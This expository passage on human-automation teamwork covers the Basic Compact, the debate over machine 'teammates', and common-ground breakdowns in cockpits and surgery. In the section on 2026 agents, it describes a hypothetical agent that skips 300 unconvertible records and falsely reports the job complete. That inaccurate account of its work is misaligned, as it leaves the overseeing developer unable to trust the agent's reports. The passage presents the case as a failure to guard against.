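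This is evidence against the assumption that advice leaves *p* unchanged. If a poor suggestion also makes the user worse at solving the problem, the pair will score lower than the formula predicts. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) reported on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can affect both how they assess the situation and which solution they prefer. Designers often keep a person "in the loop" to protect against brittleness, but this works less well if the program's mistake has already shaped that person's view.

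### Commenting on the person's solution

One response is to let the person solve the problem first. A critiquing system, or critic, then comments on the user's partial or finished solution. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for open-ended work where nobody can give the program complete knowledge, or where users are unwilling to give up the decision. For example, a critic can point out that a treatment conflicts with a patient's allergy without knowing enough to choose the best treatment.

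Woods suggested critics in 1985, partly because of studies of people asking human experts for help with a computer. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts, thought about them and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually fixed a problem, but often not the one the person had. In the better sessions, both people helped work out what the problem was. Woods wanted machines to support this by warning about side effects or reminding the user of a step the plan required.

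Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested a critic, a program that checks a person's work, in blood banks. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff must identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donated red cells. They test the patient's serum against a panel of cells with known properties and use the reactions to rule out antibodies one by one. The critic monitored this work on the screen and immediately alerted staff if they ruled out an antibody that the results did not exclude. It also checked their final answer.

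On cases within the critic's knowledge, staff who used it made no wrong identifications, while those working without it made many. On a case beyond its knowledge, staff with the critic made mistakes but did no worse than the others. This was much better than the pilots' result with the eastern route. The staff had already looked at the evidence themselves, and a comment on one step probably has less influence than a complete answer. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the two experiments involved different people doing very different work.

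A person using a critiquing program still has to do the whole job, so a hospital that bought one to save time will not save much. The program's criticism can also lead someone to abandon a right answer, and it is of little use to a person who cannot produce a reasonable first attempt.

### When to follow the machine

If a machine is accurate enough, it seems simpler just to do what it recommends. The inequality shows when this is correct. Following the machine beats filtering its advice if

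*m*/(1 − *m*) > *rp*/[(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)]

The left side is the odds that the machine is right. The table shows how accurate the machine must be before the two users described earlier would do better to follow it.

| User's accuracy alone (*p*) | Trusting user | Sceptical user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The reply is therefore right when *m* is high and *r* and *p* are low. If a user cannot tell good advice from bad and rejects answers at random, rejection helps only when *p* is greater than *m*. At *m* = 0.99, the trusting user with *p* = 0.7 would lower the score to about 0.977. If this user caught 30% of the machine's errors, they could reject no more than about seven of every thousand right answers without lowering the score, and few people are likely to be so careful. An organisation in this position should stop asking someone to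 approve every answer and holding that person responsible for the machine's mistakes.

These thresholds count all errors equally. In the example with *m* = 0.99, the trusting user introduces about seven errors for each one corrected. Filtering would still be worthwhile if the machine's errors were more than seven times as harmful as the user's, as they might be if the machine occasionally recommended a lethal dose and the user's errors only caused delay. Using the thresholds also requires measuring *a*, *r* and *p* with real users. A 2025 nursing experiment and a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations have extended this work.

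High average accuracy can also hide the cases where a check is most needed. Suppose a machine is always right on 98 cases out of 100 and right half the time on the other two. Its accuracy is 0.99, so by the table both users should follow it. But on the two unusual cases, a check by the trusting user with *p* = 0.7 would raise the score from 0.5 to about 0.6. The best approach would be to follow the machine on routine cases and check it on unusual ones, if someone can tell them apart. The program gave the pilots flying to San Antonio little help with this because it did not account for the forecast's uncertainty. Layton and colleagues suggested that it should warn pilots when a route came too close to a developing storm, or not propose such a route at all.

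## Joint activity and the Basic Compact

The flight-planning program gave the pilots no sign that it treated the forecast as certain. A human colleague who had planned a route on that assumption would probably have mentioned it, because people who work together expect such warnings from each other. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004, published as a book chapter in 2005), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues described what people expect of each other in joint work and asked how much of this a machine could do.

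Klein and colleagues started from Herbert Clark's account of conversation. Two people talking each have to follow what the other is saying, prepare their own replies and take turns, usually without a plan or anyone in charge. This makes conversation a poor guide to work that needs a leader, long rehearsal or split-second timing, so they also looked at relay races, road traffic and the coaching of high school football teams.

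Traffic did not fit the usual definitions of coordination, including one Klein had published in 2001. These definitions described people pursuing a common goal, and Klein's added a script that everyone understands. Drivers on a busy road share only the goal of staying safe, and their only script is the rules and habits of the road. They still coordinate, because each needs the others' cooperation to get home.

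### Two criteria for joint activity

Klein and colleagues call work a joint activity if the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the others do.

Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are working in parallel rather than performing a duet. Even if both play every note correctly, neither can follow when the other slows down. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together are also working in parallel, as are army units that keep to a common timetable but have no further contact.

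People can meet the criterion of intention whether they work together because they need each other's skills, because their boss told them to, or because they enjoy the company. Even two people having a furious argument meet it as long as both want the argument to continue.

A doctor and a diagnostic program depend on each other, since the program needs the doctor's data and the doctor wants its answer. The dispute about machines as teammates is mostly about the other criterion for joint activity, intention, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to intend to work with someone.

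### What the parties agree to

People in a joint activity have an agreement, which they seldom state, to do what coordination requires. Klein and colleagues call it the Basic Compact. Each party commits itself:

- to relax some of its own short-term goals so that the parties can reach longer-term ones, whether shared or separate;
- to act predictably enough for the others to plan around it;
- to acknowledge signals, show how it has understood them and indicate what it is about to do;
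- to look for and repair gaps in common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share;
- to tell the others before it drops out;
- to keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

A relay runner accepts the Basic Compact by joining the team. The compact can be weak or strong, and the parties have to keep renewing it as they work. International peacekeeping missions may have trouble keeping it up because their members are far apart and come from different cultures. Some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they could not manage a complicated one together.

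### Alice and Bob's convoy

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, used a convoy of cars to explain what a team is, and Klein and colleagues adapted the example. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice knows the way and is going somewhere near his home. Bob could follow her car without telling her. His driving would then depend on hers but not the reverse, and she might lose him at the first traffic light.

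If Alice agrees to lead him, she slows down, does not weave through traffic, and passes up a shorter route because it has too many turns. She relaxes a short-term goal by accepting that she will get home later than she could have.

Suppose Alice and Bob never speak, and a friend tells Alice that Bob will be following her. Bob is not sure she has agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he decides she is lost and leaves to find his own way. Alice sees he has gone and circles back to look for him. Or Bob takes a wrong turn, and Alice drives home because she concludes that he now recognises the area, but he is lost. In each case, one driver makes a reasonable guess about what the other is doing and ends the convoy without the other knowing. The other driver then wastes effort or relies on help that is no longer there.

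Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, formally explained why a team member cannot just leave. On their definition, people who are jointly committed to a goal keep it until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds. A member who privately discovers one of these things may stop pursuing the goal but takes on a new goal of making the discovery known to the rest. If Alice learns that the bridge to Bob's street is closed, she may give up on getting him home that way, but she has to tell him. If she were driving alone, she could change her plan without telling anyone.

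Cohen and Levesque saw no teamwork in ordinary traffic, although road signs and rules coordinate the drivers. Klein and colleagues disagreed, seeing a compact among drivers to follow the rules. On their account, a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to signal that other drivers should not expect the usual behaviour.

This disagreement matters for machines. A self-driving car can follow the rules of the road and signal when it is about to break one, so it could join the compact among strangers in traffic. But Levesque and colleagues also required team members to care about how the group's effort is going, and it is much harder to say whether a car could do that.

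How soon people notice an unannounced departure from the compact depends on the activity. Everyone can see when a relay runner fails to take the baton. In a football game, so many signals are hidden that even the people involved may not know who is still cooperating. On the road, a breach is easier to detect than compliance, because nothing unusual happens when everyone keeps to the compact.

### Phases and their costs

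According to Clark, parties coordinate one phase at a time. Each phase has an entry, a body of action and an exit. When the convoy turns at a junction, Alice indicates early and sees Bob do the same. Both cars turn, and then she checks her mirror to make sure he is still behind her. Phases can also be part of larger ones. For example, writing a paper together includes drawing up an outline, which includes collecting the sources.

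The parties recognise most phases without an announcement, from what they have agreed, from convention, from how they handled the last one, or because the situation makes the next step obvious. For example, a surgeon who exposes a particular part of the anatomy may not need to say anything, because the whole team can see what comes next. Klein and colleagues expected experienced teams to coordinate mostly in this way.

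The exit is often the difficult part, because each party needs evidence that the phase is over. Someone who presses a lift button wants to see the light come on, and someone explaining a plan watches for a nod. Klein and colleagues complained that software agents sometimes did not make clear to their operators that they had finished a task or given it up.

All of this takes time and effort away from the task itself. They listed four kinds of coordination cost, which the convoy can illustrate:

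- **Synchronisation** is time spent waiting for another party, as when Alice pulls over because Bob is stuck at a red light.
- **Communication** is the effort of managing a handover, such as agreeing by phone where Bob will take over the navigation.
- **Redirection** is effort wasted after a change of plan but before everyone has heard about it. Alice turns back from a closed road, and Bob spends five more minutes driving towards it.
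- **Diagnosis** is the extra work of finding the cause of a problem when several parties could be responsible. If the two arrive an hour late, they may argue about whether the route or Bob's driving was to blame.

Coordination takes time and effort. A relay team typically uses four runners to cover 400 metres. Twenty-four runners would be fresher, but the handovers would take more time than the fresher runners saved. Reducing the effort by signalling less is risky because it makes a breakdown more likely, but working on mutual understanding early makes later communication easier.

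Alice could also have written out directions and let Bob drive home alone. This would take her two minutes and avoid nearly all the coordination, and on an easy route it would be the better choice. The theory of joint activity describes what people need in order to work together well, but it does not show that working together is better than dividing up the work. A designer has to decide that for each task.

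### Ten challenges for designers

Later in 2004, the same four researchers and Robert Hoffman, also of the Florida institute, turned this analysis into ten challenges in building automation that is a team player. Several challenges match more than one requirement, so the last column gives only the closest.

| | Challenge | What the machine would have to do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic Compact | Accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot carry on | Basic Compact |
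| 2 | Adequate models | Work out what the others intend and whether they are in difficulty | Common ground |
| 3 | Predictability | Behave as others expect, and anticipate what they will do | Predictability |
| 4 | Directability | Let people change its behaviour as conditions change | Directability |
| 5 | Status and intentions | Make its state, limits and next actions obvious | Predictability |
| 6 | Interpreting signals | Understand others' signals, including pauses and changes of pace | Predictability |
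| 7 | Goal negotiation | Take part in revising goals when the situation changes | Basic Compact |
| 8 | Collaborative planning | Treat every plan as provisional and open to discussion | Directability |
| 9 | Managing attention | Direct people to what matters without flooding them | Common ground |
| 10 | Cost control | Help to keep coordination costs down | Basic Compact |

The list gives designers qualities to work on, but not how much of each is enough or which to give up when two conflict. For example, a machine that learns and adapts to its operator's habits gets better at the second challenge but worse at the third, because the operator can no longer count on it to behave as it did last week. Klein and colleagues noted that operators may then become reluctant to change their own habits, because they cannot tell how the machine will respond.

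### Can a machine be a party to the compact?

Klein and colleagues did not think any machine "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts that people make with each other. They reported that Woods and Charles Billings, who had studied cockpit automation, saw a basic asymmetry in how well people and machines can coordinate. A person can notice that a colleague is tired or confused and adjust. Few machines of the time could interpret such signals, and Billings and Woods were sceptical of attempts to build machines that would monitor the operator's state and adapt to it. They expected the asymmetry to make teams of people and machines difficult to design in any case.

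William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA, raised a more fundamental objection. In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science* (2004), he argued that a machine cannot collaborate at all, because collaborators need projects of their own. He used "project" to mean something that matters to a person's idea of who they are and want to be, like a painter's painting or a scientist's research. In his view, a machine has no sense of self, so it cannot have a project of its own or a joint one, and can only assist.

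Clancey based the distinction on recordings of scientists at a meteorite crater in the Canadian Arctic. In one, a biologist leans out of a boat to sample algae from a lake bed while a second biologist paddles, holds the boat steady and suggests containers. The second biologist is an expert but has no research of his own at this lake, so Clancey counts him as an assistant. In another, the first biologist and a geologist walk along a ridge, breaking open rocks together. The biologist keeps checking that the geologist can spare his sample bags. When they find a rock they both want, the geologist keeps it. Clancey says the geologist is collaborating on the biologist's project because he contributes ideas to it while pursuing work of his own.

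The recordings are good evidence that assisting differs from collaborating, and that having a stake in the work is part of the difference. They cannot show that collaboration requires consciousness, because everyone in them was conscious, including the man with the paddle.

They also do not show that an assistant falls outside the Basic Compact. The two biologists in the boat meet both criteria for joint activity, and if the one with the paddle had let the boat drift without warning, he would have broken the compact. Clancey says drivers in a convoy are only coordinating, or perhaps cooperating. He sets a higher standard for collaboration than Klein and colleagues set for joint activity, so a machine that fails to meet his standard could still meet theirs.

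Clancey's other example comes from the Apollo 17 mission. An astronaut in Houston kept track of sample bags for the two astronauts on the Moon, told them where equipment was and warned them when time was short. Clancey thought a software assistant could take over much of this role. At one point, one of the astronauts on the Moon asked Houston when they should leave, got no answer, and after seventeen seconds began checking whether his companion could hear him. He expected an acknowledgement, and he would need one just as much from a program.

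Klein and colleagues agreed with Clancey that people do not coordinate with machines the way they do with each other. They kept the word "teamwork" because they thought it could help designers prevent unpleasant surprises. A designer who asks what a good colleague would do may remember to have the machine report that it is struggling. They did not want machines to copy people in every respect, and compared that demand to insisting that an aeroplane flap its wings.

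They also thought some machines might one day enter a limited compact, as a young child can. Such a machine would take language literally, anticipate events poorly and miss nuances, so the people working with it would have to compensate.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Calling a machine a teammate may help designers but mislead users. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist specialising in user interfaces, discussed the ten challenges in his 2022 book on human-centred AI. In an extract published as *Hitting the Books*, he asked whether designers could deliver the perfect teammate or whether users would be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He preferred to call devices that people control "tele-bots". He also worried about designers, saying in Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* (2022) that the metaphor seems to encourage them to imitate human abilities instead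 of using what computers do distinctively well. In the same article, Lionel Robert, who studies robots at the University of Michigan, warned that people who treat robots as peers may expect them to take responsibility.

People easily come to think this way. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, ran an experiment with 56 participants and found that those who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to feel part of a team with it. Since an instruction was enough to produce this feeling, it is not evidence that the computer will do its share. Clifford Nass later became a critic of robot teammates, arguing with Victoria Groom in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people would come to find them untrustworthy and reject them. Both claims can be true, because a machine can make people feel part of a team more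 easily than it can behave like a good teammate.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, defends the teammate metaphor. Its committee admitted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, but thought designers should know the criteria for an effective teammate and try to meet them. The committee distinguished teammates from tools by interdependence. A soldier relies on a helmet or a map, but neither has a role to coordinate with the soldier's. An AI system that acts with some independence does have such a role, and the committee expected the need for coordination to grow as these systems became more capable.

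Johnson and Vera had made the same argument using the term "teaming intelligence" for the knowledge and skills for managing interdependence. They pointed out that pilots typically need longer training to qualify on more advanced airliners than on their predecessors. This fits the argument, although pilots also have more equipment to learn on newer aircraft.

The National Academies committee thought that teammates could be nonhuman and unequal, but that a human should be in charge of any team that includes AI. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, and nobody expected a dog to search as a person would. The dogs are good evidence that people can coordinate with very different partners, but weaker evidence about software, because a search dog has a handler who has learned to read it and who explains its behaviour to everyone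 else.

Shneiderman and the committee partly have different audiences in mind. He worries mainly about what users will believe, while the committee was writing for people who design and study these systems. An engineer can use the ten challenges as a checklist and still sell the product as a tool. Bruni and co-workers, who build such systems for a living, found the whole debate "quite sterile" and proposed the word "sidekick", one of the words Shneiderman had warned against.

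### The agents of 2026

Klein and colleagues had in mind autopilots, planning programs and early software agents. Today's AI agents are built on language models, and they plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software. In a theoretical paper, *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether ideas about teamwork developed for more predictable partners still apply to these agents. They identified three things that people cannot be sure of: what an agent will do on the way to its goal, whether what it writes is well founded, and whether it will behave the same way next time.

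An example helps show which parts of the compact an agent can keep. A developer asks an agent to move a shop's customer records to a new database overnight while she rewrites the web pages that read those records. The two depend on each other because her pages have to match the format the agent chooses.

Agents meet the commitment to acknowledge signals better than they meet the compact's other commitments. An agent can restate a request in its own words, point out an ambiguous instruction and say what it will do first, which hardly any software could do in 2004. But a good paraphrase is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a colleague, because fluent output can hide a weak basis, as Lou and colleagues point out. For example, an agent may promise to leave the postal addresses alone and then reformat them.

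Repairing misunderstandings has also become much easier. Klein and colleagues noted that online directions could offer the fastest or the shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. An agent can now ask which roads and landmarks the traveller would recognise. It can also ask the developer whether a customer who has bought nothing for five years still counts. Like a person, it cannot ask about a difference in understanding that neither side has noticed.

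The agent can adjust its work to suit the developer's goals, for instance by copying the records in small batches so the shop stays open. It is less clear that the agent gives anything up, as Alice does when she takes the slower route. Clancey's objection still applies, but it makes little difference to the developer as long as the agent does the work her way.

Predictability is a bigger problem. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it works, so neither the developer nor the company that built it can say in advance exactly what it will do. The developer can restrict which files it may access, which makes the worst outcomes less likely but doesn't make the agent's steps easier to predict.

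An agent that finds it lacks a password can stop and say so, which meets the commitment to signal before dropping out. If the agent crashes overnight, however, it sends no message, and the developer can't tell that it has stopped working. A fairly easy fix is a separate program that alerts the developer when no progress report has arrived for ten minutes. A false report of completion is harder to deal with. Suppose 300 records will not convert, and the agent skips them and reports that the job is done. It has dropped out of part of the task while appearing to complete all of it. The alert program will not detect this, so the developer has to count the records.

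The counting is coordination work, and with agents such work tends to fall on the person. An agent loses nothing by waiting for an answer, and it can produce more in an hour than someone can check in a day. More frequent progress reports may not help. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated updates can widen a divergence instead of correcting it, for example if the developer planned each of her changes around a mistaken report.

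The compact also has to last. A human colleague who makes an agreement is still the same person days later, and has a reputation to lose by breaking it. Lou and colleagues note that the "same" agent can behave differently after a change to its model, instructions or memory, sometimes without the user's knowledge. They add that shared norms and accountability do not restrain agents the way they restrain human teammates.

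The comparison with a young child is out of date for language, since taking words too literally is no longer the main weakness. The broader claim, that no machine could enter *fully* into the compact, still holds in 2026, mainly because agents fall short on predictability and continuity. How often agents break each commitment will differ between agents and tasks, and has to be measured. Meanwhile, the developer can build some of the compact into the system around the agent, with a timer for silence, a count of false exits, and a fresh trial on a few records whenever the agent changes.

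## Common ground and how it breaks down

The Basic Compact commits people to look for and repair gaps in common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Klein and colleagues introduce common ground with a conversation between two anaesthetists during brain surgery. While the senior one is away checking on another patient, the heart rate of the patient in surgery falls. The junior one treats this and pages him, but the treatment overshoots and the heart beats too fast. The senior anaesthetist looks at the monitors as he walks back in and says, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning fast. The junior replies that this is better than "nice and bradycardic", meaning slow.

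The senior anaesthetist learns from this reply that the heart had been too slow, and the two can start looking for the cause. An outsider would learn almost nothing from it. The reply can be short because both anaesthetists already know that a slow heart is the greater danger in this operation.

### What makes knowledge common

Two people can believe the same thing without it being common ground. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language* (1996), Herbert Clark imagines that he and his son each think they have an understanding that Clark will be home at six. Clark thinks so because he left a note for his son, and his son thinks so because he left a note for Clark. Neither has seen the other's note, so their beliefs match only by luck.

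Common ground seems to require each person to know a fact, to know that the other person knows it, to know that the other person knows that they know it, and so on forever. Some philosophers and linguists concluded that common ground cannot exist, since nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. Even stopping after four levels would require 30 separate beliefs for two people and 120 for three.

Clark agreed that nobody thinks like this. He replied that people instead keep track of a basis for what they share. When he and his son look at a shell on a beach, the basis is the scene in front of them. A fact is common ground for a group if there is some basis that meets three conditions:

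- everyone in the group has information that the basis exists;
- the basis indicates to everyone that the others have this information too;
- the basis indicates the fact to everyone.

These conditions imply the endless series, but the philosopher David Lewis had already explained in 1969 that it is "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Similarly, a person can understand what an even number is without listing every one. This answers the objection, because father and son only have to notice the beach, the shell and each other.

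People can still be wrong about what they share, because each person acts on their own belief about the common ground, and these beliefs can differ. Clark might think they both thought the shell was a snail's, while his son thinks they both thought it was a conch. They would discover the difference only when Clark mentioned "the snail shell" and his son asked which one he meant.

People are often good at judging what others know. Clark describes a study in which students at Columbia University estimated how many of their fellow students could identify various public figures. Their estimates correlated 0.95 with the actual numbers. But the students relied too much on their own knowledge. About half could name General Alexander Haig from a picture, and they expected him to be much easier to identify than the other half did.

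### Grounding

People add to their common ground through a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding (*Grounding in Communication*, 1991). In a conversation they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Alan spoke the question at the start, but he didn't succeed in asking it until Barbara had checked what he said. A contribution to a conversation therefore has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it.

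Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both people in a conversation believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so how much evidence they need depends on what they are doing. Gossip requires little checking, but a telephone number is useless if one digit is wrong. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. The two people may also set different criteria. For example, a father may keep testing whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child is satisfied.

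A listener can show understanding by saying "uh huh", continuing to pay attention or giving a relevant reply. If every "uh huh" needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation could progress. In practice, the acknowledgements end quickly because a relevant reply both shows understanding and continues the conversation.

Clark and Brennan also relied on the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed in 1986. It holds that people in a conversation try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. This would explain why speakers often say something imperfect and let the listener help. In one experiment, a speaker trying to identify an abstract figure called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a questioning tone that invited the partner to ask for more. A perfect description would have taken longer to plan,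 and the speaker could not know in advance what the partner would recognise.

Davies (2006) tested this principle by coding how much effort speakers put into what they said in recorded dialogues. The results gave stronger support to the idea that speakers minimise their own effort than to the principle. In a team, people who mainly save their own effort will sometimes leave a check to a partner who doesn't do it either.

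The medium also affects how easily people can check that they understand each other. A listener can say "okay" in the middle of someone's sentence without disrupting it, but typing "okay" in a shared text conversation takes more effort and may interrupt the other typist.

### A process with three parts

Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of communicating, testing, updating and repairing what people understand about each other, not as a state of having the same knowledge, data and goals. A team loses common ground even while building it, because its members see different information and interpret events differently. For example, a briefing given at eight in the morning may be out of date by ten.

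Identical knowledge would not be desirable either. A surgeon and an anaesthetist work together because they know different things. Reconciling their views takes extra effort, but it may lead to a better decision.

Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts. **Initial common ground** is what the parties bring with them, including their training, the hospital's usual procedures and what they know of each other's habits. **Public events so far** are what has happened during the activity. Both anaesthetists knew that the surgeons had not yet reached the damaged blood vessel, but the heart rate fell while the senior anaesthetist was away, so someone had to tell him. **The current state** is what the parties can observe now, such as the readings on the monitors. Two people may look at the same scene and wrongly assume they interpret it the same way.

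Some of the most useful common ground concerns the team itself, such as who does what, which routines the team can carry out, and who is tired or under pressure. Klein and colleagues list six activities that maintain common ground, which in an operating theatre might include:

- preparing, by agreeing beforehand when the junior anaesthetist should call for help;
- sustaining it with reminders and clarifications, even when nobody seems confused;
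- updating a colleague who has been out of the room;
- monitoring whether the others still seem to be following;
- noticing anomalies, such as a request that makes no sense at this stage of the operation;
- repairing the misunderstanding once someone has found it.

### The joint action ladder

To monitor a colleague's understanding, a person needs to know what counts as evidence of it. Klein and colleagues use Clark's joint action ladder, whose four rungs are attending to a message, perceiving what it contains, understanding it and acting on it. With an email, this means noticing it has arrived, reading the words, grasping what the sender wants and doing something about it.

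Evidence that a listener has reached a higher rung is usually evidence that they have reached the lower ones too. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, give the example of a man who asks a woman whether she was there when "they erected the new signs". She asks which signs, he explains, and she says no. Her answer shows that she understood the question, so she must also have heard his voice and identified the words. This inference can occasionally fail. A colleague might send the right file without having opened the email that asked for it, because he had already planned to send it.

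Inferring up the ladder is much riskier. A read receipt shows that somebody opened an email, but that person may have closed it without reading it, and even a careful reader may misunderstand it. People make such inferences constantly because they would get little done if they confirmed every message.

### The Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown

Klein and colleagues describe a case in which common ground broke down over a talk on decision making. Gary had given the talk in Scotland and arranged for his colleague Dave to repeat it in Vienna. He asked his production associate, Veronica, to give Dave "the presentation". Gary meant everything he had used, including the handouts for an exercise, but Veronica thought he meant only the slide file. Dave confirmed that he had received it. The day before Dave was due to leave, Gary talked to him and discovered that Dave was trying to put together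 the missing materials himself.

They call this pattern the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It has four steps:

1. Party A believes that party B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he or she is supposed to.
3. B therefore does not ask about it.
4. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation that B knows.

People who know they are missing information can ask for it, which often fixes the problem. In this breakdown, B doesn't know anything is missing and so doesn't ask, which makes A more confident that B already has the information. A then interprets what B says and does on that false assumption, and may explain anything odd in increasingly elaborate ways until something happens that A cannot explain away.

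Klein and colleagues found another case in a flight simulator, where researchers presented an airline crew with a fuel leak in one wing. Such leaks are rare, so the crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make one wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle. He asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to work out that they were losing fuel.

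When the crew watched the recording, the captain and the flight engineer thought they had found the culprit. The first officer asked to see it again and objected to the question. The aircraft had been handling badly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he had lost track of the others' discussion. He had assumed they knew about the leak. Since he was managing to keep it level, he had truthfully answered that he was not having trouble.

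The breakdown also occurred on a real flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead and, with the captain's agreement, arranged a new route around it. The first air traffic control centre approved the change. The next centre rejected it and put the aircraft back on its original route, and the captain agreed. The aircraft became trapped south of the storms and circled while the crew waited for a gap. When fuel ran low, the crew flew through the storms to Miami, the only usable airport in the area.

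The four steps fit both cases if the captain is party A:

| Step | Fuel leak | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| A believes B knows | The captain assumes the first officer knows he is asking about the aircraft's balance | The captain assumes the controller at the next centre knows about the storms |
| B does not know, or know that he or she should | The first officer has lost track of the discussion and thinks the others already know about the leak | The controller has incomplete weather data and is concentrating on other routes |
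| B does not ask | The first officer says "No" without asking what kind of trouble the captain means | The controller restores the old route without asking about the weather |
| A takes this as confirmation | The captain takes "No" as evidence that the gauge is faulty | The captain takes the instruction to be an informed decision and accepts it |

In the simulator, the first officer made the same mistake about the captain. He believed the captain knew about the leak, so he saw no need to mention how badly the aircraft was handling. On the Miami flight, the dispatcher could have explained the reason for the new route, but he was responsible for about thirty other aircraft, considered the matter settled and did not know that the next centre had reopened it.

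These cases show how the breakdown happens, but not how often. Klein and colleagues say it is frequent but give no rate, and they chose examples in which something had gone wrong. People also make many silent assumptions that turn out to be correct and so go unreported.

One possible remedy is for the recipient to report back what they took the message to mean. Klein and colleagues thought this might have helped if Veronica had named the file she sent, since Gary might then have asked about the handouts. But they doubted that reporting back generally works. Veronica would probably have given such a detailed report only if she had been unsure what to send, in which case she could have asked. They thought Gary would have done better to explain his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same programme in Vienna.

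Reading back works well for telephone numbers because only the exact words matter. It would not have helped the Miami flight, because the captain could have repeated the old route perfectly and the controller would have heard nothing wrong. If the captain had added that the aircraft had changed course to avoid storms, the controller would have had a reason to reconsider.

### Shared models, awareness and displays

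Researchers also study shared mental models, which are team members' similar understandings of the equipment, the task and each other's roles. Two surgeons who learned the same procedure in different cities have similar models of it when they first meet, but those models become common ground only once each surgeon has reason to believe that the other knows the procedure too.

Shared situation awareness is a match between people's understandings of what is happening now. Both anaesthetists knew the heart was beating fast before either spoke, because both had looked at the monitors. The senior one's remark made this common ground, and the junior one also learned from it that his colleague didn't know about the earlier fall. A researcher who asked each of them separately about the heart rate could get perfectly matching answers without learning whether either knew what the other knew.

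A shared display does not guarantee common ground either. The US Department of Defense tried to create it in command posts with a "common operating picture", a single map of the whole battlefield. During one exercise, a brigade commander heard about a critical event on his radio and saw it appear on the large screen. He could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed the change, so he radioed him or her to point it out. In Clark's terms, the screen indicated the event to the commander but not that the staff member had seen it.

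Common ground can break down when people are looking at different parts of the same document. In *Common ground in electronically mediated communication*, Monk imagines an architect and her client discussing a plan over a video link. The plan is too large for the screen, and the client has scrolled to a bedroom that the architect cannot see. He refers to something "up there on the left", and it takes them some time to realise that they are talking about different things. Monk suggests linking the two screens so that they scroll together. Both people would then see the same part of the plan, although the architect could still be looking at the wrong corner of the bedroom.

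Seeing what a partner is doing can help people maintain common ground. Clark and Krych had 28 pairs of students build ten Lego models. One student described each model and the other assembled it. For half the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the person giving instructions, and these pairs were much slower. Another ten pairs worked from taped instructions and made many more errors. When the blocks were visible, builders held a block up or poised it over a possible position, and the person giving instructions often changed a sentence halfway through in response.

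The Lego experiment does not entirely separate the effect of common ground from that of having more information, because removing the barrier also gave the instructor more information about the model. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, an article in the journal Discourse Processes, argues that a proper test must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. Still, the builders' gestures suggest that common ground had some effect, since there is little point in holding up a block for someone who cannot see it.

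### When the partner is a machine

Navigation services in 2004 could not handle a request for the "least confusing" route, which requires more than accurate data. A neighbour giving directions might ask whether the traveller knows the old fire station, and choose another landmark if she looks puzzled. A navigation service that stored her past journeys could infer which roads were familiar to her, but it might wrongly count a junction as familiar when she had only passed it in the dark.

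According to *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, establishing common ground with a machine is typically one-sided, because the person does almost all the work, and fixed, because the machine does not adapt to what the person knows. Common ground can therefore easily break down when a person expects the machine to do its share of this work.

Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which this happened to experienced pilots. Each pilot had programmed an approach to runway 24 left, along with altitude limits for points along the way. Air traffic control then changed the runway to 24 right. When the pilot entered the new runway, the automation deleted the altitude limits, although they still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Four of the 18 pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who noticed, 12 did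 so too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

A human copilot would have kept the limits, or at least asked about them. The pilots saw the automation accept the new runway and inferred, up the ladder, that it still had the rest of their instructions. The designers could have prevented this breakdown fairly easily, because the software deletes the limits at a known moment and could display a question about them first. It is much harder to design a question about a misunderstanding nobody has foreseen.

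## Common ground between people and language models

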